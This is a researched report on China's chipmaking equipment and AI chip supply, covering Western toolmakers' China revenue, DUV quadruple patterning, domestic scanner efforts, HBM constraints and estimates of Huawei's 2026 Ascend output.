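Chinese toolmakers can benefit only if they can build the machines. NAURA warned in October that shortages of certain components were putting pressure on some deliveries, although its orders were still growing. It did not name the components, which could be parts that export controls restrict, such as some valves and gas controllers, or parts that toolmakers worldwide are all trying to buy at once. A general shortage should ease as suppliers expand, but one caused by controls would last until Chinese companies learned to make the parts.

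The weak third quarter is therefore hard to interpret. Missing parts probably held back some of NAURA's sales, but its revenue also depends on when customers finish their trials. A machine ordered during the 2026 boom may not count as revenue until 2027 or 2028.

### What Western toolmakers sell in China

Applied Materials' sales in China were $2.51 billion, or 28% of its revenue, in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). A year earlier they were $2.55 billion, or 35%. China's share fell because sales grew quickly elsewhere, especially in South Korea, the United States and Europe.

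China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from a peak of 45% in early fiscal 2024 to 29% in late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. The company also uses a narrower measure that excludes its smaller businesses, so the two series should not be mixed. On the narrower measure, China's share was 25% in the same quarter of 2025, according to a call transcript from MarketBeat (2025).

Lam Research depends more on China. It earned $2.89 billion there in the quarter that ended in September 2026, or 35% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). The share was 26% in the previous quarter and 43% a year earlier. Lam's Chinese revenue in the September 2025 quarter was $2.28 billion, according to OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*, so its sales there rose by about 27% over the year even though their share of the total fell.

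In October 2025 Lam had forecast weaker sales to China, saying that new restrictions would cost it about $600 million of Chinese revenue in 2026 and bring China below 30% of its sales for the year, according to Alpha Spread. One strong quarter shows that Chinese customers still wanted Lam's machines and could legally buy many of them, though it does not disprove the annual forecast. KLA and Tokyo Electron sell to the same fabs. Both are among the five Western equipment makers that together made 39% of their 2024 sales in China, according to the House Select Committee on China.

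Chinese toolmakers have so far grown without making American sales collapse, because China's fabs expanded enough to buy more from both. That could change when the expansion slows. Fabs would then have to choose between suppliers, and officials would want them to choose Chinese ones.

### Whether lost sales reduce Western research

Toolmakers pay for research out of their sales, so one argument against export controls is that each lost Chinese order leaves them less money to develop the next generation of machines. If so, the controls could eventually weaken the companies whose lead they are meant to protect.

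The restrictions have certainly cost Applied Materials sales. They closed about 10% of the Chinese market to the company in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that share in fiscal 2025, according to TrendForce's report on its earnings call. Applied sold roughly $8 billion in China in fiscal 2025. Assuming the restrictions closed a fifth of the market, and Applied would have won the same share there as in the rest, they cost it about $2 billion in sales and $1 billion in gross profit that year.

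That is a large sum, but Applied did not cut research spending to cover it. In the first nine months of fiscal 2025, it spent $2.65 billion on research and about $5.06 billion on dividends and share buybacks. In the same period of fiscal 2026, research spending rose 15% to $3.06 billion, while revenue rose 11%. Sales growth then accelerated, and quarterly revenue reached $10.41 billion in the autumn, up 53% on a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Full-year revenue rose 21% to $34.45 billion, as 권 (2026) reported in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*.

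Applied could have kept funding its research in 2026 even if it had lost all its Chinese sales. Those sales brought in about $1.26 billion of gross profit in the July quarter, assuming the company's average margin. Without them, and with other costs unchanged, its operating profit would have fallen from $3.08 billion to about $1.8 billion, after $1.1 billion of research spending. Lam is also expanding its laboratories. Lam Research's *Lam's Oregon Lab Expansion Launches to Accelerate AI Chip Innovation* describes a new research building in Tualatin, Oregon.

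However, these figures come from a boom. Chip equipment sales have always risen and fallen sharply, and in a weak year the loss of Chinese orders would reduce profit by a much larger share. Managers might then cut research that they can easily afford now.

The controls may do more harm by strengthening competitors. Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, complained in November 2025 that foreign companies could still serve Chinese customers that Applied could not. If a Japanese company fills an order that Applied cannot, the United States loses the sale and China still gets the machine. An order filled by NAURA or AMEC also gives a Chinese toolmaker the production experience it needs to improve.

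For now the Chinese companies have much smaller research budgets. In the first nine months of 2026, NAURA spent 5.43 billion yuan and AMEC 3.22 billion, about $1.3 billion together. Applied alone spent more than twice as much over nine months of its own fiscal year. But AMEC's spending was 31% of its revenue, compared with about 13% at Applied. AMEC also says its costs per employee are less than half those of international competitors, so its research money probably buys more engineering work per dollar than Applied's does.

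## Lithography without the most advanced machines

Chinese companies now sell etching and deposition machines in quantity, but China's most advanced chips still depend on scanners from ASML. Without EUV, SMIC has used DUV scanners and multiple patterning to advance well beyond the 16/14 nm generation, where US controls on fabs begin.

### How fine a line a scanner can print

Much of a chip consists of parallel lines. The distance from one line to the next is the pitch. Half of that distance, the half-pitch, is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equal. The finest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is:

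half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1, but the water in immersion scanners raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the photoresist, the photomask and the angle of the light.

Engineers can lower k1 with better materials and masks, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure. The lines on a mask split light into several beams, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. The lens must collect at least two beams to reproduce the lines, since one beam alone produces uniform brightness. At a k1 of 0.25, two beams just fit at opposite edges of the lens.

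| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Plausible k1 | Half-pitch | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 nm | 80 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm | 26 nm |

Even at the k1 limit of 0.25, immersion DUV can resolve features only down to about 36 nm, while EUV can resolve them down to about 10 nm. ASML's newest EUV scanners have a numerical aperture of 0.55, which gives a resolution of about 8 nm at the k1 in the table.

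The finest repeated lines on a 7 nm-class chip have a pitch of roughly 30 to 40 nm, at most half the smallest pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure.

### How quadruple patterning works

In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the thickness of a film sets the final spacing of the lines. Starting from a pitch of 80 nm, the fab could proceed as follows:

1. The scanner prints lines with an 80 nm pitch. An etching machine turns them into ridges of temporary material, called cores, and trims each core to a width of 30 nm.
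2. A deposition machine coats the cores with a film 10 nm thick, on the sides as well as the top.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down. This removes the film from the tops of the cores and from the floor between them, but leaves it standing on the sides.
4. Another etch removes the cores. Each core leaves two thin walls behind, and the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. The fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new cores. Each wall leaves two more, and the pitch falls to 20 nm.
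6. A final etch carves the pattern into the layer underneath.

Each printed line has become four, with lines and gaps all 10 nm wide. The technique is called "self-aligned" because the film sets the position of the new lines, so the fab does not have to align a second exposure with the first. For the 30 nm pitch of a 7 nm-class chip, a fab could start from lines at a 120 nm pitch, which an immersion scanner prints easily.

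The result is a regular grid, but a circuit needs lines of different lengths, so the fab uses more masks to cut the lines where they should end.

SiCarrier's best-known patent, granted in late 2023, covers the use of quadruple patterning with DUV scanners to reach some of the dimensions of 5 nm chips. López's *Meet SiCarrier, the Little-Known Company Powering China’s Cutting-Edge Chip Production* relays reports that the patent was the source of Huawei and SMIC's 7 nm technology. The patent may have helped, but the dates make it unlikely to be the source. SiCarrier only started in 2021, and by 2022 TechInsights had found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. TSMC had already used the same general approach, DUV with multiple patterning, to make its first 7 nm chips in 2018.

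Quadruple patterning shifts much of the difficulty from the scanner to the deposition and etching machines. This partly suits China, because AMEC and NAURA make good etchers. But the deposited films must have the same thickness everywhere. That requires atomic layer deposition, in which Chinese toolmakers are still weak.

### The cost in time, errors and yield

A 7 nm process that uses only DUV needs roughly 19 multiple-patterning masks for the transistors and the first two layers of wiring, according to a comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. TSMC's N7+, an early process with EUV, needs about ten. A fab whose scanners have time for 190,000 exposures a month could process 19,000 wafers with ten masks, but only 10,000 with 19. Each extra mask also requires another round of coating, developing, etching, cleaning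 and measuring.

Small errors in the first steps affect the final pattern. If the cores in the example come out 32 nm wide instead of 30, the gaps between the final lines measure 10, 12, 10 and 8 nm in turn, so half of them are off by 20%. Unevenly spaced wires carry signals at different speeds, and two wires that are too close may touch.

The cuts need precise alignment as well. To cut one 10 nm line, a fab might use an opening 20 nm wide, which extends 5 nm into the gap on each side. If the scanner misplaces the opening by more than 5 nm, part of the line remains, and a larger error damages the line next to it. Uneven gaps reduce this margin.

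Tom's Hardware also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density near 0.14, about double that of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes. Foundries usually give this figure in defects per square centimetre. SMIC's process is good enough for commercial chips, but defects reduce the yield of a large AI die more than that of a small phone processor.

Companies that can buy either kind of scanner have been moving away from multiple patterning. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing it with single EUV exposures because they cost less. Fouquet has an interest in selling EUV scanners, but the memory makers' purchases of them lend his claim some support.

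### What SMIC has made with DUV

SMIC says little in public about its advanced processes, so the best evidence comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory cuts open a finished chip and measures it under an electron microscope. The bitcoin-mining chip of 2022 was a simple design that repeats one small circuit many times. In September 2023, TechInsights found that SMIC had made the main processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone on N+2, an improved 7 nm-class process. This was stronger evidence of SMIC's ability, because a phone processor combines many kinds of circuit and Huawei needed millions of the chips.

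In December 2025 TechInsights identified the next version, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. It found N+3 denser than N+2 but still much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

A teardown can establish who made a chip and how fine its features are. Epoch AI notes that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC, so Huawei's name on a package does not mean that SMIC made the die. But a teardown of one working chip cannot show how many others failed.

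Epoch AI compares the processes by transistor density, the number of transistors that fit into a square millimetre.

| Process | Millions of transistors per mm² | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3, in mass production | 113 | Huawei Ascend 950 and 960 |
| SMIC N+4, planned | About 137 | Probably the Ascend 970, due in late 2028 |
| TSMC N3P, in mass production | 224 | Nvidia Rubin |

A die made on N3P can therefore hold about twice as many transistors as an N+3 die of the same size. SMIC's name for the process doesn't indicate its generation. Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm node in one place and says its density matches a 5–6 nm process in another.

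### Why further gains without EUV are small

Moving from N+3 to N+4 increases density by only about 20%, which means shrinking the pitch by about 9% in each direction. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5 nm process before the end of the decade. SMIC could add more rounds of patterning, but each would slow production, raise costs and increase the risk that the process fails.

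The holes that connect one layer of wiring to the next are harder to multiply than lines, because coating the sides of a core does not work as simply for holes scattered across a circuit. If one exposure can print holes no closer than 80 nm apart, a fab needs up to four exposures to place them 40 nm apart in both directions, and about eight to place them 28 nm apart. Doubling the density of the holes doubles the number of exposures, and the fab must align each one with the rest.

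TSMC aims to start production of a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class process by 2029, so Epoch AI expects its transistor density to stay roughly double SMIC's. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package and, later, by stacking logic dies, neither of which requires finer lines.

The Chinese state could pay SMIC to keep making expensive wafers, as it already supports many unprofitable suppliers, but scanner time is harder to buy. Chinese fabs have spent the past two years getting more out of their installed scanners through upgrades from secondary channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. CXMT also needs immersion scanners because it makes its newest DRAM with multiple patterning. Unless China can make its own scanners, every additional exposure takes scanner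 time away from other wafers.

### SMEE's machines and claims

The state-owned company SMEE built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry 193 nm scanner, in 2011. According to TrendForce, SMEE said in May 2025 that its 90 nm dry scanner had entered mass production. Tom's Hardware reported that this was still SMEE's most advanced product on sale in 2026, but wrote elsewhere that the SSA600 had never achieved sustained commercial sales, so "mass production" may mean only a few machines.

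Reports of an SMEE scanner for 28 nm chips have twice turned out to be wrong or premature. In late 2023 an SMEE shareholder said the company had developed such a machine, then retracted the statement. In December 2025 some Chinese sources thought a machine in a government contract could make 28 nm chips. But the machine used 248 nm light, an older technology than the SSA600's, and had a resolution of 110 nm.

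In November 2026 SMEE presented a new generation of machines for wafer production and advanced packaging. The company said that more than 90% of the key components in the wafer machines were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

If the claim about components is right, foreign governments would find it harder to stop SMEE's production. But a high share of Chinese parts does not make a scanner print finer lines. Reaching 90% Chinese parts is easier with a dry scanner for older chips than with an immersion scanner, which needs a better laser, better optics and more accurate stages to move the wafer. The packaging machines may help Chinese AI chips sooner, because the wiring that joins dies in a package is much coarser than the wiring inside them.

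### Chinese immersion scanners in fab trials

Shanghai Aishengna is ahead of SMEE in immersion lithography, and its first five scanners are now in fab trials. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports that the company was founded in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan and has no website. Potkin's source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. The Information, a technology news site, reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

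ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners a year and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. Aishengna's output would be about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and, if Aishengna meets its target, about 12% in 2027. Meeting the target will depend on suppliers. Most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and late deliveries by local suppliers held back production in 2026.

How well the machines perform in a fab also matters more than how many there are. JP Morgan analysts said that yield, alignment, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers are what count in volume production. No figures for any of these are public. Nikon's experience suggests that competing with ASML is hard even with a finished product. Nikon has made scanners for decades, but it sold only 11 immersion systems in its 2024 fiscal year and none in the first three quarters of the next.

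To run a scanner, a fab also needs a track, a suitable photoresist and a steady supply of spare lasers and optics. Tom's Hardware found that Chinese suppliers were behind in all of these.

| Item | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Tokyo Electron, with 89% of the world market in 2022 | Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class and is working on 14 nm |
| Photoresist for 193 nm light | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, with 72.5% together | Under 1% of the immersion type |
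| Laser | Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton and Coherent, with over 80% together | RSLaser has a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm-class scanners |
| Projection optics | Zeiss, ASML's only supplier | Still believed to lack good substitutes |

Photoresist shows how long these gaps can last. The Chinese company Nata passed a customer's tests in December 2020 but has sold little since. The chairman of another supplier, Xuzhou B&C, thinks China is five years from mass-producing its most important advanced resists.

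Even a mediocre Chinese immersion scanner could help SMIC. Many layers of a 7 nm chip are coarse enough for a single exposure, so SMIC could print those on Chinese machines and save its ASML scanners for the layers that need the best alignment. Chinese scanners would also partly protect SMIC from a US ban on selling it new DUV scanners or servicing the ones it has.

Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different achievements. PhoneArena's *SMIC is testing the first Chinese-built immersion lithograhy machine* gives 2027 as the year SMIC is expected to use the Yuliangsheng scanner, a forerunner of Aishengna's, in 28 nm production. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked in June 2026 when China would have a commercially viable scanner that could make 7 nm chips. Its median answer was 2035, with a range of 2032 to 2038. The news of Aishengna's production came a month later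 and is a reason to consider somewhat earlier dates, although five machines on trial for 28 nm chips are still far from a commercial 7 nm scanner.

### The EUV prototype

Replacing ASML's EUV scanners would be a much larger task. In these machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses.

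Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. After ten mirrors, less than 3% of the light is left. If each mirror reflected 65% instead, only about 1.3% would reach the wafer, and each exposure would take about twice as long.

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025) reports that China has a prototype lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The article relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. A team that included former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Some recruits worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components from EUV and DUV scanners, while a camera films each desk.

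By December 2025 the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The builders had made theirs larger to get more power.

The prototype's main weakness was its optics, because the team could not get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state research institute, had found a way to bring EUV light into the optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work. Other parts came from old ASML machines, second-hand markets and, according to two sources, the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

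Producing the light is an early step. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that progress would be meaningful if the light source were powerful and reliable enough and did not cause too much contamination. Tin from the droplets can settle on the mirrors and reduce the light they reflect.

To print a working chip, the team also needs mirrors accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, masks that reflect EUV light, a photoresist that responds to it, and stages that align each layer with the one below. A few good chips would prove that these parts can work together. But a fab would need many such machines that all gave the same results, each exposing wafers quickly, with few breakdowns and an acceptable yield.

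The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date is for volume production. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its machines came in 2019.

China could well need less than those 18 years. It knows that the method works, has hired people who know how ASML did it and can study ASML's parts. But ASML could buy the world's best components from companies that developed them alongside it. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype, but to build scanners in series, China would need its own suppliers for the mirrors and everything else.

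There is little public evidence of progress in 2026. Stratfor's *China* (2026) cites a July report in The Information that Chinese companies were developing EUV prototypes. Potkin wrote the next day that an EUV machine was still years from production. Epoch AI does not expect China to succeed in producing advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### ASML's sales in China and its view of the gap

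China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025. Its share fell to about 16% in the first half of 2026, and to 14%, or roughly €1.3 billion, in the second quarter. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that ASML expects about 20% for the whole year, which would require a higher share in the second half.

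Much of the decline in China's share comes from growth elsewhere. ASML's total sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, and the company warned that it could not keep up with demand for AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026). If total sales grew by 30% over the year while China's share fell from 33% to 20%, revenue from China would fall by about a fifth. Fouquet said in October that Chinese demand remained strong and that new fabs should support it in 2027 and beyond.

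ASML also earned €2.8 billion worldwide from maintenance and upgrades in the second quarter. Its former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said that ASML cannot use export-controlled American spare parts when it services machines in China.

ASML does not regard Chinese scanner makers as a competitive threat. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that Fouquet said in October 2026 that they had made no significant progress and lacked the drive to do so. In April 2025, he had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. The Shenzhen team had completed its prototype, which was still secret, a few months earlier.

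ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned the same month that Fouquet spoke to Caixin that the Match Act would speed up Chinese development. Dassen hoped American politicians would drop the idea after the midterm elections, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). The two executives' views are compatible if Chinese fabs have little reason to try a domestic scanner while they can still buy ASML's. They also suit a company that wants to keep selling to China, since a weak competitor makes exports look safe and a ban look counterproductive.

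Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Global Times that Chinese lithography would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. That is much earlier than the AI Futures Project's median of 2035, although Xiang did not say which chips the machines could make. Xiang's dates are plausible for older chips, where one exposure is often enough and a fab can tolerate a slower scanner. To make 7 nm chips, a Chinese scanner would have to align roughly 19 masks about as well as ASML's machines do, and no published trial has tested that.

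## Memory, yield and the number of AI chips Huawei can make

SMIC can make 7 nm-class logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, but the memory that each chip also needs is scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that only about one in six will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Together, the 1.5 million chips would have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year.

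### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

A simple model of yield assumes that defects fall at random on the wafer and that a single defect ruins a die. The share of dies that work is then:

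Y = e^(−area × defect density)

Suppose there are 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 70% of dies would work if they were the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor (137 mm²), an example Epoch AI uses. For the Ascend dies, the formula gives:

- 665 mm²: e^(−6.65 × 0.26) = 18%
- 400 mm²: e^(−4.00 × 0.26) = 35%

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones, ignoring losses at the edge. From each wafer, SMIC would get about 19 working large dies, enough for nine 910Cs, or 62 working small dies, enough for 31 Ascend 950s. Using the smaller dies would double the total area of working silicon.

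The advantage of small dies shrinks as a process improves:

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07, roughly TSMC's N5 and N6 | 63% | 76% |
| 0.14, SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC's 7 nm process | 39% | 57% |
| 0.26, the example above | 18% | 35% |

The model somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. SMIC doesn't publish its yields.

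Even at a 35% yield, the supply of logic dies would not limit Huawei's chip production in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million good dies, or just under 3,000 wafers a month. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that SMIC will be able to make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2026. The Ascend 950s would need about 5% of that capacity.

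### Why high-bandwidth memory is hard to make

To make HBM, a manufacturer etches deep holes through memory (DRAM) wafers, fills the holes with metal, grinds the wafers down to tens of micrometres, and stacks eight or more dies with their connections aligned. Thin dies crack and warp, bonds fail, and heat builds up inside the stack. The DRAM dies are also larger than ordinary ones and must meet stricter requirements, so fewer pass the first test.

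Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated the combined effect of these losses at CXMT. They assumed that about 35% of its dies for eight-layer HBM3 pass testing and that 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, which leaves about 25% of the original dies. If every added die carries the same risk, a process that completes 70% of eight-layer stacks would complete only 59% of twelve-layer ones.

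CXMT also has a financial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, and in 2026 ordinary DRAM earns CXMT a higher margin. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's operating margin at about 70% in the first quarter, almost all of it from ordinary memory. They still expect government pressure to move more of its wafers to HBM.

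### The foreign stockpile

Huawei's chips have so far relied mostly on South Korean memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the US controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

Huawei stockpiled logic dies in the same way. By the same estimate, it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. These kept production going while SMIC expanded. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of both stockpiles in 2026.

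Smuggling adds an unknown amount of HBM. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays The Information's account of one route, which exploits how US rules treat packaged memory. A chip design firm orders processors too weak for data centre use. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung or SK Hynix HBM to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for the processor. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and discard the processors. Many HBM stacks crack or warp on the way.

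A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a newer generation than HBM3, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but such a steep rise suggests smuggling fell far short of demand. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes the whole chip sells for about $20,000.

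### CXMT's progress

Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on October 28 that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Two unnamed sources put the HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. It will probably cost more than the foreign product.

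CXMT is going ahead because its customers have few alternatives. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory grew more expensive. Samsung was already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, so CXMT remained at least one generation behind.

Export controls slow CXMT, but it can partly work around them. Patel and colleagues found that the best bonding machines were restricted, but that CXMT could run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. They also found that it could buy tools for making the vertical connections from Japan. Chinese packaging companies such as Tongfu can do much of the stacking.

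### Huawei's own memory

Huawei says it has designed two kinds of memory for the Ascend 950. The 950PR uses the cheaper kind, HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT uses the faster kind, HiZQ 2.0. One of the company's chairmen called both HBM in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025).

HiBL 1.0 is probably not HBM in the usual sense. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The chip also has only half the bandwidth of the 910C. Epoch AI concludes that the memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, and CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities. Huawei can therefore make the 950PR without using its scarce HBM.

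The origin of HiZQ 2.0 is less clear. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that Huawei was shipping its own HBM, but did not name the manufacturer. Huawei will present a custom HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to Faisal (2026) in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*. The design has five layers of silicon and 4,096 data lines per stack, twice as many as HBM4.

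A memory stack with more data lines can run each line more slowly for the same total bandwidth. To move a terabyte a second, a stack with 4,096 lines needs about 2 gigabits a second on each, while an HBM3E stack with 1,024 lines needs about 8. The lower speed could suit a manufacturer with a weaker process. But Huawei's design bonds whole wafers together, so one bad die ruins the whole stack. If 80% of the dies on each of five wafers worked, only 33% of the stacks would work, even with perfect bonding.

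Evidence also conflicts on how much Huawei relies on its own memory. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, presents Huawei's custom HBM as a breakthrough that supports the 950DT and its successor, the 960DT. Stan relays that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both accounts could be true if Huawei has a working design but can't get enough of the memory made.

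The main estimates of Chinese HBM measure different things:

| Source | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | CXMT's output in 2026 | About 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | CXMT's wafer capacity for HBM | 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 100,000 in 2028 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chinese HBM in Huawei's 2026 chips | Enough for 240,000 950DTs, or about 1 million stacks |
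| Reuters, October 2026 | CXMT's HBM3E | 20–30% yield, with limited production about to begin |
| Downing, November 2026 | All Chinese memory makers | None yet producing HBM in volume |

Wafer capacity at the end of a year is a poor guide to how many chips are finished during that year. Epoch AI treats the capacity estimates as year-end levels and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate of how many AI chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The reports from October and November suggest that even this lower estimate may be too high.

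### How Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support.

The largest group is 750,000 950PRs, a number that comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. They use no conventional HBM.

Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C starts with the 13 million stockpiled stacks and assumes that 80%, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so each working chip uses ten if a fifth of packages fail. The older 910B needs half as many. Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025, which used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI also assumes that smuggled memory went into chips in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs.

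The 950DT needs faster memory than the stockpile contains. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, supply enough for 240,000 chips, and smuggling supplies enough for 80,000.

The computing power of these chips can be expressed as a number of Nvidia H100s, or H100-equivalents, using Huawei's own specifications. Xu said that 384 of the 910C chips together perform 300,000 trillion operations a second, or 781 trillion each. An H100 performs 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so a 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100. On 8-bit numbers, the 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51.

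| Chip | Memory source | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-like memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly from its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations. These chips average about 3.9 H100-equivalents each, or 23 million in total. Huawei would produce 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia, or about two weeks of Nvidia's production. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%.

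The smuggling figure is the least certain part. Epoch AI calculated it by dividing unusual revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors allegedly involved, by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, a 24-gigabyte stack costs $360, which fits the broker's prices from a year ago but not the November 2026 price of $4,000. If the distributors received $100 per gigabyte in 2026, the same revenue would correspond to enough memory for only 12,000 950DTs instead of 80,000.

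The 950DT may also have arrived too late to add much to Huawei's 2026 total. According to 中财网's summary, volume supply starts at the end of 2026 or in early 2027 because of production capacity, not demand. Without any 950DTs, Huawei's total would fall to 1.18 million chips and about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1% of Nvidia's.

H100-equivalents also measure only peak arithmetic speed. They leave out memory, networking and software, and Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI therefore expects the gap in actual use to be wider.

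### Why SemiAnalysis expected fewer chips

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year and fewer in 2026. They wrote that it would not reach even 1 million without more foreign HBM. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every available logic die.

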